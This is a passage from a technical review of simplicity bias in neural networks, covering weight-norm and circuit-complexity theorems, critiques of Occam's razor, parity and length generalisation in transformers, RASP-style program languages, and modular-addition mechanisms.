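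One way to show that real labels have low complexity is to encode them using a trained network's predictions, so that well-predicted labels take few bits. The encoded labels, a compressed copy of the network and a decoder together form a complete program that produces the labels from the inputs. If the encoding takes 0.3 bits per label for 10,000 two-class labels and the compressed network takes 3,000 bits, the program is about 6,000 bits long, ignoring the decoder. Fewer than one in 2^3,900 random labellings have a program that short.

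Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, to far fewer bits than a direct listing would take. The labels are therefore almost certainly not random, but this is weak evidence that a short program produces them. A 6,000-bit program is short only compared with a 10,000-bit listing, and a smooth rule that gets most labels right also saves thousands of bits.

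Their second experiment tests how general the preference is. They arranged each row of tabular data, on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, as an image and trained convolutional networks on these images. Neighbouring "pixels" had no special relation to each other, yet the networks generalised, and compression bounds of the kind that Lotfi and colleagues developed accounted for most of their performance. The bias of a convolutional network is therefore useful well beyond images. But it could be a bias towards smoothness, since similar rows in a table often have similar labels.

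The third experiment measures program length more directly. Goldblum and colleagues defined simple languages for generating number sequences, in which they could find the length of each sequence's shortest expression. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with shorter expressions, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. The bias could come from the training data, since people wrote most of it and may prefer simple sequences themselves. However, the researchers also found a bias toward low-complexity sequences in language models with random weights, which have not been trained on any data.

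The result for random weights is better evidence than a correlation with LZ complexity, because it uses the actual shortest description in a stated language. However, these languages can express far less than a universal computer. Like the earlier test on an untrained GPT-2, this one measures only generated sequences.

### The smallest weights that compute a function

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a much closer link to program length. The theorem concerns a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and adds a blank position to its working text after each pass, so its memory keeps growing. It can therefore run any program, unlike ordinary networks, which perform a fixed number of steps.

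All its weights are multiples of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum size. Let ‖θ‖_p^p be the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. For p = 2, this is the quantity that weight decay reduces. Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat's theorem is

min ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the minimum runs over all looped transformers that compute f, of any size. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

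At fixed precision, each nonzero weight contributes at least δ^p to the norm, so the left side is at least N, the number of nonzero weights. It equals N when every nonzero weight has the smallest allowed size.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program by listing its N nonzero weights. Removing every neuron that has only zero weights leaves at most about N neurons. Each remaining weight then takes about log₂ N bits for its position and, when most weights are small, a few more for its value. With 1,000 nonzero weights, the positions take about 10,000 bits. A fixed program can read the list and simulate the network, so a function whose shortest program is much longer than N log₂ N bits needs more than N nonzero weights.

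The other half turns a program into a network by hiding the program in the positions of the nonzero weights. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has so many ways to place 1,000 nonzero entries that the choice can encode about 11,400 bits, even if all the entries have the same value. Musat's network reads such a table as follows:

1. Two counters step through the rows and columns of the table.
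2. A small circuit checks whether each entry is zero and recovers the program bit by bit.
3. The network stores the program in its working text.
4. A fixed set of weights simulates a universal computer, which runs the stored program on the input.

Each nonzero weight in the table thus carries about log₂ K(f) bits, which matches the cost of listing it in the first half.

This is the best theoretical support for the algorithmic reading, because the theorem does not involve smoothness. It does not involve running time either, so a short program needs only small weights even if it runs for a very long time. The result appears in a preprint, and Musat discloses using language-model tools extensively to construct the proofs and write the appendices, and reports carefully checking every construction.

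The theorem is less informative about functions with short programs. A network needs some fixed number of weights to simulate a universal computer, and when K(f) is small, this number can exceed all the other terms. Majority and parity both have very short programs, so the theorem doesn't determine which of them needs the smaller norm.

Convergence to the limit is slow even for large programs. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000. The formula in Musat's proof uses a table with about 375,000 nonzero entries, and a more exact count of the possible tables reduces this only to about 146,000.

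### Weight decay as compression

Musat uses the theorem to interpret weight decay. Training with weight decay minimises the loss on the data plus an adjustable penalty λ times the norm. Under the universal prior, the natural quantity to minimise is instead the length of a two-part code, in which K(f) is the length of the function's description. If λ has the right value for the task, the function that minimises the weight-decay objective also has nearly the shortest possible two-part code. Each nonzero weight represents a number of bits about equal to the logarithm of that code length, so the right λ grows with this logarithm.

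"Nearly" here means that the ratio of the two code lengths approaches 1, though their difference can still be large. A 1,010,000-bit solution is only 1% longer than a 1,000,000-bit one, but its posterior probability under the universal prior is smaller by a factor of 2^10,000. The two solutions could also behave very differently on new inputs.

Musat also derives an error bound that depends on the norm but not on the total number of weights. For a looped transformer that fits all n training examples, the main term is N log₂ N / n if its N nonzero weights all have the smallest size. With 1,000 such weights and a million examples, this is about 1%. Like the earlier compression bounds, the bound is lower for networks that have a short description in a particular code.

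### Small circuits with a smoothness condition

Most networks in use don't loop without limit, so circuit size may be a better measure of simplicity for them than program length. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2026) aims to show that training ResNets (networks with residual connections) comes close to finding the smallest circuit that fits the data. Minimal circuits retain much of the statistical power of minimal programs, except on tasks where a short program has to run for a long time.

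A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can only approximate a real-valued function. Suppose approximating f to within an error ε takes at most c·ε^(−γ) gates. The exponent γ measures how fast this upper limit grows as ε shrinks. If γ = 3, for example, halving ε multiplies the limit by eight.

Jacot finds that the problem changes when γ exceeds 2. He calls this the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime because averaging random samples reaches an error of ε with about ε^(−2) samples. In this regime, the difficulty of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their difficulties, however many functions there are. The set of functions below a given difficulty is therefore approximately convex, so a mixture of two functions in it is not much harder than either. Convex problems are often easy to solve step by step, whereas no known method for finding minimal circuits in general does much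 better than brute force.

To connect circuits with networks, Jacot defines a complexity R(θ), which adds up the sizes of the weights, counting a weight more if it has a larger effect on the output. If one deletes connections at random and enlarges the surviving weights to compensate, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε of the original, ignoring constant factors. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, however large the original network was. A circuit of roughly this size can compute the pruned network's output.

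The main theorem bounds a function's ResNet complexity from both sides. Leaving out constants and small corrections to the exponents, for any ω above 1:

- If circuits of size ε^(−ω) approximate a function and the function is smooth enough, its ResNet complexity at level ω is finite.
- If a function's ResNet complexity at level ω is finite, the function is smooth, and circuits of size ε^(−2ω) approximate it.

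The exponent doubles between the two statements, so translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square its size. With ω = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, a circuit of about 1,000 gates could grow to about a million. Minimising R therefore guarantees only that the resulting circuit is no larger than the square of the smallest possible size.

The smoothness in the theorem is Hölder continuity. For some fixed C and some exponent α between 0 and 1,

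|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^α

for all inputs x and y. A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, fails this condition although a tiny circuit computes it. Most Hölder functions of many variables need enormous circuits. Jacot therefore describes the ResNet measure as a mix of computability and regularity, two properties that are almost independent for inputs with many dimensions.

Hölder continuity is a weaker condition than low sensitivity, because it limits how steeply the output changes with distance but not how often it changes. Parity of seven bits extends to a zigzag function of the bits' sum, with a slope of at most 2.65 in any direction. The smoothness term therefore does not heavily penalise parity, even though no function of seven bits is more sensitive.

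Jacot also argues against explaining generalisation by smoothness alone. With N examples, the guaranteed error for Hölder functions of d inputs falls as N^(−2α/(2α+d)). For 784 pixels and α = 1, halving the error takes about 2^393 times as much data. For functions with small circuits, the exponent is −2/(2+γ), which doesn't depend on d. At γ = 18, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data.

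This is a good argument against relying on Hölder continuity, but it doesn't rule out every kind of smoothness. Random ReLU networks favour low-frequency functions, a much narrower set than the Hölder-continuous functions, and natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

### The best network and a typical network

Both theorems describe the network with the smallest possible norm or complexity, but they don't imply that training finds it. Jacot's R also differs from the quantity that ordinary weight decay penalises. He leaves convergence to future work, where he hopes to find a similar measure that is both convex and easy to differentiate, so that gradient descent would provably reach a near-minimal circuit.

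One could instead train on program length directly. Shaw and colleagues prove in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) that transformers have training objectives whose minimum gives the best possible compression of any dataset, up to an additive constant, as the limits on computing resources rise. An additive constant is a much tighter guarantee than Musat's ratio. But they also report that such objectives may be hard to optimise, so there may be no practical way to reach a good minimum.

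Random draws from a Gaussian prior over a large network's weights almost never have small norms, so we can't use a small norm to argue that they encode short programs. With a million independent weights and a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared norm falls between 9,900 and 10,100 in practically every draw. The prior's density is highest near zero, but networks with much smaller norms take up too little of the weight space to matter.

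Musat proves a stronger version of this for looped transformers. Draw all the weights independently from the same distribution, let the network grow without limit, and allow the distribution to change with the network's size. There are two cases:

| Expected number of nonzero weights | Result for almost every network |
|---|---|
| Grows without limit | Its norm exceeds any fixed value |
| Approaches a finite number | It never outputs anything, for any input |

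The sparse networks produce no output because an output requires several nonzero weights that connect to each other, and a few weights scattered at random over an enormous network almost never connect.

Putting a prior on functions directly, with a probability that falls exponentially with the smallest norm, doesn't work either, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. The number of functions that need N nonzero weights grows roughly like 2^(N log₂ N), faster than any exponential penalty β^(−N) shrinks.

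Given these results, the obvious argument from Musat's theorem to a claim about P(f) fails, but random looped networks may still be biased towards short programs. A network with a large norm can compute a simple function, since many of its weights may have no effect on the output. Musat leaves open whether networks give a useful prior over programs as the number of nonzero weights grows. The coding-theorem bound doesn't answer this, because it only limits how probable complex functions can be.

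### What the word "simplicity" adds

Sterkenburg argues that even if someone proved that random networks favour short programs, calling this a simplicity bias would not explain why networks generalise. Every probability distribution has an ideal code that gives more likely objects shorter descriptions, so every predictor favours objects with short descriptions in its own code. The cosine network that produces parity more often than majority has a simplicity bias in this sense, and so does a network that favours smooth functions.

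The universal prior seems to escape this objection because universal computers can imitate one another, but Sterkenburg argues that the prior's guarantee comes from giving some weight to every computable predictor, whether or not short programs get the most. He supports this with a theorem about the coin flips that generate the program. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, twenty heads in a row have a probability of about 12% and twenty tails a probability of 10^(−20), although both strings have 20 bits. Yet biased coins yield the same family of universal priors as fair ones if the universal computer is allowed to differ. The same prior can therefore have one description in which shorter programs are more probable and another in which they need not be.

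Sterkenburg's objection to the claim that networks approximate the universal prior is harder to answer. An actual predictor has to be computable, so it loses the universal prior's guarantee. For any computable predictor, one can also choose a universal computer and a time limit that make it count as an approximation, so the claim alone doesn't rule out any computable predictor. Sterkenburg accepts that the match between P(f) and LZ complexity reported by Mingard, Rees and colleagues is interesting, and sees it as a starting point for finding out which data suit this particular bias.

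Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that justifies applying Occam's razor to single functions. Classical learning theory has a theorem connecting the size of a class of functions to generalisation, which is why theorists could call small classes simple. The guarantee depends only on size, so a class of 1,000 functions has the same guarantee whether its members are simple rules or random tables. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore see no added reason to prefer a smooth function or a short program because it is called simple.

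PAC-Bayes bounds don't fill this gap, because they are tight only if the prior suits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to support the assumption that it does, but don't endorse any of them. The world might be simple, though they think this is too sweeping to explain much. People might also collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A more modest option is to justify the bias separately for each kind of task.

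The objection is strong against using Occam's razor as a justification, but it does not address what networks favour. A bias towards smooth functions differs from a bias towards short programs, as the majority vote with recorded tie-breaks illustrates. If Sterkenburg is right, this difference matters more, because generalisation then depends on whether the data match the particular bias.

### Simplicity relative to available information

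In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) agree that no absolute notion of simplicity exists, but they defend a relative one. They begin with a learner who sees that a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0 at x = 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits all three examples, and it gives 9 at x = 0.

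Learning theory gives no reason to prefer either guess. The first belongs to the class of straight lines on these numbers, which has 361 members. The second belongs to the class of functions made by adding a straight line to x³ − 4x², which also has 361 members. A learner gets the same guarantee against overfitting whichever class it uses to fit the data.

Past success with straight lines doesn't establish that they will work on the next problem. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and that straight lines fail in as many of the possible continuations as they succeed in. They therefore think that Goldblum and colleagues, who argue from the success of low-complexity models on real data, don't justify the choice of bias. Evolution doesn't justify it either, because if a population started with every possible function in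 equal numbers, the creatures that survived three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

Some bias must therefore exist before any learning. Ebtekar and colleagues propose *accessibility*, which depends on the information a learner already has. They measure it by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves or computes something. For a reader who has memorised *Hamlet*, the title is enough to retrieve the text, but a reader with no copy needs the whole play. To make this precise, they give a universal computer read-only access to a store q, which holds everything the learner already knows. M^q is the universal prior for this computer. For any rival predictor, they prove that

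total loss of M^q − total loss of the rival ≤ information about the data in the rival's code that q lacks,

up to a constant that depends only on the computer.

A rival predictor could beat M^q by about 1,000 bits if its code contained 1,000 of the labels to be predicted, but a million random digits in its code wouldn't help, because they carry no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information. A learner therefore can't obtain a much better predictor than M^q without first obtaining more information about the data.

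This answers part of Sterkenburg's case. The choice of language is no longer arbitrary, because q contains every language the learner has. The justification also doesn't assume that the world is simple. If M^q predicts badly, every predictor available to the learner predicts nearly as badly or worse.

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that approximation remains a difficulty, because M^q is incomputable and every computable predictor can do arbitrarily worse than some rival. They treat M^q as the ideal for unlimited computing power and cite signs that networks are moving towards it. In one study, a network trained on the outputs of random programs learned to approximate Solomonoff's predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data alone can't explain its success on new inputs, so the network must also have had a suitable bias of its own.

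Applying the idea to P(f) requires deciding what to put in q. If q contains the network's architecture and weight distribution, then every frequent function is accessible, by the coding-theorem argument. This would hold for any network, so it couldn't explain why only some networks generalise. If q contains only ordinary programming tools, parity is about as accessible as majority, yet wide random ReLU networks almost never produce parity on long inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias of weight space extends to all short programs.

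## Short programs that are not smooth: parity and length generalisation

A bias towards short programs and a bias towards smooth functions lead to different predictions only where a short program computes a rapidly varying function. Parity is the standard example, because a short program computes it even though flipping any input bit changes the output.

### Three ways to fail at parity

Wide random ReLU networks almost never compute parity on long inputs, but the evidence for transformers is weaker. Bhattamishra and colleagues never found five-bit parity among the random transformers they sampled. Even if a random transformer were a thousand times more likely to compute it than a function chosen uniformly at random, the sample could still have missed it.

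A low prior probability makes parity harder to learn from part of its truth table, but a network may also fail because its architecture cannot express parity or because gradient descent does not find weights that compute it.

Transformers have difficulty learning parity even though they can express it, whereas a perceptron can't express even the parity of two bits. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) reviews proofs that no transformer can compute parity at all lengths under two simplified models of attention. These proofs don't apply to ordinary transformers, because those also use layer normalisation. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but they could not find such a solution by gradient descent.

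In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the parity of 30 bits, written as +1 and −1 so that parity is their product. The network failed to learn it, even from 100,000 examples. The same network succeeded when the researchers trained it first on the examples with few −1s and gradually added the rest. Reordering the examples changes neither the network's prior nor what it can express, so the original failure must have come from optimisation.

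### Why transformers that compute parity are fragile

Hahn and Rofin trace transformers' difficulty with parity to attention, which takes weighted averages over the input positions. If a layer spreads its attention over all n bits, changing one bit moves the average by only about 1/n but flips the parity. The network must therefore amplify a difference that shrinks as the input gets longer.

It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which greatly magnifies signals whose spread is tiny. Let C be a number that grows with the size of the weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Hahn and Rofin prove that

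C × average squared magnification ≥ average sensitivity / √n.

For parity, the right-hand side is √n, so the weights or the magnification must grow with input length. For majority, the right-hand side stays roughly constant, because average sensitivity grows like √n.

Strong magnification also amplifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin's second theorem covers transformers that are much wider than they are deep and whose outputs are +1 or −1. On long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by a mean squared amount of at least about

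average sensitivity / n.

For parity this is 1, the same error as a model that always outputs 0. For majority it falls towards zero as the input gets longer. A transformer that computes parity is therefore almost isolated in weight space, because nearly all its neighbours compute functions that are much less sensitive on long inputs. This connects two of the causes of failure, the small volume that parity takes up and the small region that gradient descent has to find.

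In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, trained transformers that computed parity became steadily more fragile as the inputs grew longer. Those that computed majority, copied the first bit or averaged the bits were orders of magnitude less fragile, and their fragility changed little with length. In transformers learning the parity of 25 bits, fragility rose sharply just as the training error dropped to zero.

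In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin used random ten-bit functions instead of parity. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of each function's 1,024 inputs, then used each transformer's predictions to fill in the rest of the truth table. The completed tables were less sensitive than the true functions. They then trained new transformers on the full true and completed tables, and those that fitted the completed table were less fragile than those that fitted the true one.

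The theorems concern very long inputs and transformers without causal masking (which stops a position from attending to later ones). They describe the shape of the loss around a solution and don't prove where training ends up. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the idea to other functions, arguing that functions of higher degree require larger weights and produce higher curvature.

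The difficulty is specific to the architecture, since random LSTMs favour parity.

### Filling in withheld inputs

Abbe and colleagues study which function a network learns when the training data leave out a whole region of the input space and many functions fit the rest. They call this setting "generalization on the unseen".

Take the parity of two bits, f(x₀, x₁) = x₀x₁, and never show the network the input (−1, −1). The function x₀ + x₁ − 1 also fits everything the network sees:

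| x₀ | x₁ | True rule, x₀x₁ | Alternative, x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (withheld) | +1 | −3 |

The true rule has degree 2 and the alternative has degree 1. Thresholding the alternative gives AND, which outputs +1 only when both bits are +1, so it misclassifies the withheld input.

Abbe and colleagues embedded this problem in 15-bit inputs in which 13 bits were irrelevant. Transformers without causal masking learned a function very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1. More generally, these transformers tended towards the *minimum-degree interpolator*, the function that fits the training data with the least weight on the highest-degree terms. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers had a weaker preference for it and learned a mixture of the two functions.

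The proof of this preference covers networks with random hidden units in which only the output weights are trained, under conditions on the activation function and for rules that involve few of the inputs. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest output weights. With d inputs, a term of degree k needs squared weights that sum to at least about d^k, so high-degree terms need much larger weights. The cause is the same decline with degree that appears in the kernel's eigenvalues.

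Parity also shows how this preference can prevent *length generalisation*, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. Abbe and colleagues treat the number of −1s as the length of an input. If training inputs contain at most two −1s, the lowest-degree fit depends only on the number w of −1s:

1 − 2w + 2w(w − 1).

This gives the correct values 1, −1 and 1 for w = 0, 1 and 2, but gives 7 for w = 3 and 17 for w = 4, and stays positive for all larger w. The researchers trained a fully connected network on 15-bit parity and found that the fewer −1s they allowed in the training inputs, the smaller the true parity term was in the learned function.

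Adding new positions causes a similar failure. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator of short inputs ignores every position beyond the training length. The interpolator is therefore wrong whenever the true rule depends on those positions.

### Functions that networks fail to "see"

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the proof that random perceptrons favour low-entropy functions, made a related concession while defending the simplicity account in an online exchange. He said he did not claim that every function with low Kolmogorov complexity has a large volume in weight space, and that a network normally can't "see" some of these functions properly. His main example is the identity function on binary numbers, which copies each input bit to the matching output. A fully connected network trained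 only on odd numbers won't reliably copy even ones. He expects the same difficulty with recognising palindromes.

Minimum-degree interpolation accounts for the identity example. The last bit of an odd number is always 1, so a constant output of 1 fits the training data and has a lower degree than copying the bit. A program can apply one copying rule to every position, but a fully connected network has separate weights for each, so learning to copy the other bits doesn't help it copy the last. Skalse points out that the identity function is also smooth, since each output bit depends on only one input bit. A network can therefore fail to learn a function from incomplete data even when the function is smooth and has a short program.

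Another participant suggested that a feed-forward network may be unable to learn algorithms that repeat the same procedure many times, even when those algorithms can be written as short programs. Skalse considered the choice of complexity measure an open question that matters in practice, and described much of the work on new architectures as an effort to let networks learn more kinds of functions.

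### Short programs in a transformer's own language

If simplicity depends on the architecture, one can measure program length in a language that matches the architecture. RASP, which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a language for the computations a transformer can do. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues define RASP-L, a restricted version whose programs they expect transformers to be able to learn. A RASP-L program can apply the same operation to every symbol, or select earlier positions that meet a condition and combine their values. It can't contain loops, and the only arithmetic it can do on positions is to compare them or move to the next one.

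"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. The paper also proposes a stronger "toy model", in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. This would be a version of Solomonoff's preference for short programs, but in a much weaker language than a universal computer's.

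Their results on transformers trained from scratch include these:

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Performance on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect up to length 150 after training up to length 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to length 10 |
| Copy a string of distinct symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to length 40 |
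| Copy a string with repeated symbols | None found | Fails |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance at five or more symbols beyond the training length |

The two copying tasks, one with distinct symbols and one with repeated symbols, are the most informative pair. The same ordinary program solves both, and in both each output symbol depends on one symbol of the original string, so neither general program length nor smoothness predicts the difference between them, but program length in RASP-L does. With distinct symbols, a transformer can find its place by looking up the symbol it has just written and copying the one that followed it in the original string. With repeated symbols this search is ambiguous, and the network needs precise arithmetic on positions.

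Zhou and colleagues also test the conjecture against minimum-degree interpolation. The target was the AND of 20 bits, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores those five bits, so it would score 50% on a test where half the inputs have a 0 among them. A transformer scored 100%. A one-line RASP-L program can search the whole input for a 0, and excluding the last five positions would take extra code.

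This result is compatible with a preference for some forms of smoothness. Averaged over all inputs, the AND of 20 bits is about 24 times less sensitive than the AND of 15, so a preference for low average sensitivity would also favour the correct answer.

Abbe and colleagues reply that such cases arise when nearly all the inputs are relevant. When they trained a transformer on four-bit parity with one bit fixed, it almost recovered the true rule if there were no other inputs, but learned the lowest-degree function when they added a few irrelevant ones. Causal masking also mattered. A causally masked transformer without positional information gave the true two-bit rule a coefficient of 0.55 when the first bit was fixed, and about zero when the second was. Neither account predicts the behaviour of all transformers.

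*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes the inference that a task is easy to learn if a short program solves it. A large random transformer probably mixes many computations chaotically, so training may not find a short program even if one exists. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict success, and don't claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

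Zhou and colleagues could not prove that a task lacks a RASP-L program, because they had not fully formalised the language. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the positions that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. It can compute majority by counting the 1s and the 0s and comparing the totals. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity, even with the extra operations they allow for nearby positions and repeating patterns of positions.

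Their guarantee applies to an idealised learner. For each maximum length n, it does the following:

1. It considers transformers that are correct on every input up to length n/2.
2. It picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention based on position alone.

If the task has a C-RASP program, then for all sufficiently large n the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. This is because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one fails on some input, and it is ruled out once n is large enough for the learner's data to include that input.

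The theorem therefore assumes a bias towards simple transformers rather than deriving one from random weights or gradient descent. Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights tend to keep the position term small, but they leave the analysis of training to future work.

A separate argument shows why some tasks fall outside the framework. A transformer that meets the framework's conditions needs only about log N bits of information about the first N symbols to process the next N. That is enough for a count, but copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires all N bits.

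Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. Of 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, 13 had C-RASP programs. The transformers generalised on those 13 and failed on the other four. LSTMs did well on all 17.

One of the failures shows that a smooth function can lack a C-RASP program. The task is to decide whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. A short program solves it, and the function is insensitive, since on average only about 1.5 positions in a long random string could change the answer. Transformers still fail on longer strings because the task has no C-RASP program. The arithmetic of odd and even is not always the obstacle, since deciding whether a string of a's has even length does have a C-RASP program if the network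 can use repeating patterns of positions.

Tests in 2026 support these predictions. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably on languages with such a program, but their accuracy collapsed beyond the training length on the others. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) applies the same approach to planning problems and predicts failure wherever a problem contains parity or the last-letter task in another form.

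The theory is less informative about how long training inputs must be for a model to generalise to longer ones. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) calculates a sufficient length for a restricted class of two-layer programs, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do this for C-RASP programs in general. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, an upper bound on the required length exists, but it can grow exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far and obtains a polynomial bound by measuring the length of inputs in compressed form. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses an extended language, C\*-RASP, but the guarantee still relies on an idealised learner.

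### Writing out the intermediate steps

A transformer can compute parity if it writes down a running answer, called a scratchpad. At each step, it reads one new bit and the previous parity, then writes the updated parity. Each step's output depends on only two symbols, however long the input is, so each step has low sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained this way showed little fragility even at lengths of around 300.

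Zhou and colleagues also labelled the input positions so that the network could track its position in the input. Some transformers trained on inputs up to length 30 computed parity perfectly at length 50, and all those trained up to length 40 did. On the most-frequent-symbol task, however, a scratchpad that required a longer RASP-L program made the answers worse.

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) moves the repetition inside the network by running longer problems through the same layers more times. It reports better length generalisation than its baselines on tasks that can be solved by repeating a RASP-L step, including parity, copying and addition.

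In these successes, the network only has to learn one easy step, which has both a short program and low sensitivity, and repeating that step computes parity. The results therefore don't show that networks prefer short programs to smooth functions.

### Changing the activation function

Another way to help networks learn rapidly varying functions is to change the bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for better activation functions than ReLU. They described each candidate by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current candidate, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by adding up the changes in its output along straight lines between training examples.

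The search gained very little on image classification. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant close to one already in wide use. When the networks had to predict the class of the same images as a single number, the learned activations were clearly better and produced more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, so more complexity wasn't always better.

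Modular arithmetic is closest to parity, because in both a short rule produces a rapidly repeating pattern. For addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks. The learned activations for such tasks looked like sine waves whose frequency depended on the modulus.

These activations were tuned on the task itself, which gave them an advantage. Teney and colleagues partly address this by learning a single activation for 22 algorithmic tasks. It scored 61.5% on average, compared with 19.9% for ReLU and 54.0% for activations learned on one task and tested on all 22. The gain therefore doesn't depend on fitting the activation to one rule, although the researchers tested it on the same 22 tasks they used to learn it.

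## From a simple function to an algorithm inside the network

Some writers take simplicity bias as a reason to think that trained networks contain general algorithms, meaning procedures that give the right output on every input of a kind. That inference needs four premises:

1. Random weights favour simple functions.
2. Training keeps that preference.
3. A function that is simple on the tested inputs follows the same rule on other inputs.
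4. A network that computes such a function does so by a compact procedure.

The sampling experiments support the claim about random weights, at least for smooth or compressible functions, and comparisons of SGD with random sampling partly support the claim about training. Both kinds of experiment record only outputs on a fixed list of inputs, so they cannot establish how a function behaves on other inputs or how a network computes it.

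### Beyond the tested inputs

Let f be the table of outputs on the tested inputs, and let g be a longer table that agrees with f and also covers some untested inputs. Among random networks that compute f, the share that also compute g is

P(g | f) = P(g) / P(f).

A large P(f) doesn't determine how this probability splits among the possible continuations on untested inputs. The two-input perceptron without an added constant is an extreme case, because it can compute OR but not XOR. If it outputs 0 for 00 and 1 for both 01 and 10, it must also output 1 for 11, as OR does, although XOR is also a short rule. If the true rule is XOR, the perceptron fits all three tested inputs but gets 11 wrong.

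A prior based on program length, such as Solomonoff's, favours programs that keep following the same rule, because a program that changes rules needs extra bits to specify where to switch. The penalty is small if the tested inputs share an obvious feature. For example, if they are all odd numbers, a program needs only a few extra bits to switch rules on even numbers.

Given part of a function's input-output table, networks tend to fill in the rest in whatever way is smooth for their architecture, as in minimum-degree interpolation. They therefore follow the true rule when it is also the smooth continuation, but it isn't enough for the rule to have a short program.

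### One table, many mechanisms

P(f) adds up all the weight settings that give the table f. If we could sort them by their mechanism m, the sum would be

P(f) = Σ P(f, m),

where the sum runs over all mechanisms. A compact procedure and a collection of partial rules with the same outputs both contribute to the same P(f).

Suppose a random network implements the compact procedure whenever 1,000 yes-or-no choices about its weights come out right, which has probability 2^(−1,000). A particular collection of partial rules might need 3,000 such choices, making it 2^2,000 times rarer. But if 2^2,500 different collections compute f, and no weight setting implements two of them, their total probability is 2^(−500). Nearly all random networks that compute f would then use partial rules, even though f has a short program.

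### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is a good task for studying mechanisms inside a network. Addition modulo 59 starts again at 0 after 58, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Researchers can check all 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs. The rule fits in a one-line program, while a list of every answer takes about 20,500 bits.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had found a small transformer that solves such problems by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, report that similar networks can use a different method. Both methods place the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. They then differ:

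- The *clock* multiplies the coordinates of the two points to find the angle w(a + b). It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.
- The *pizza* takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

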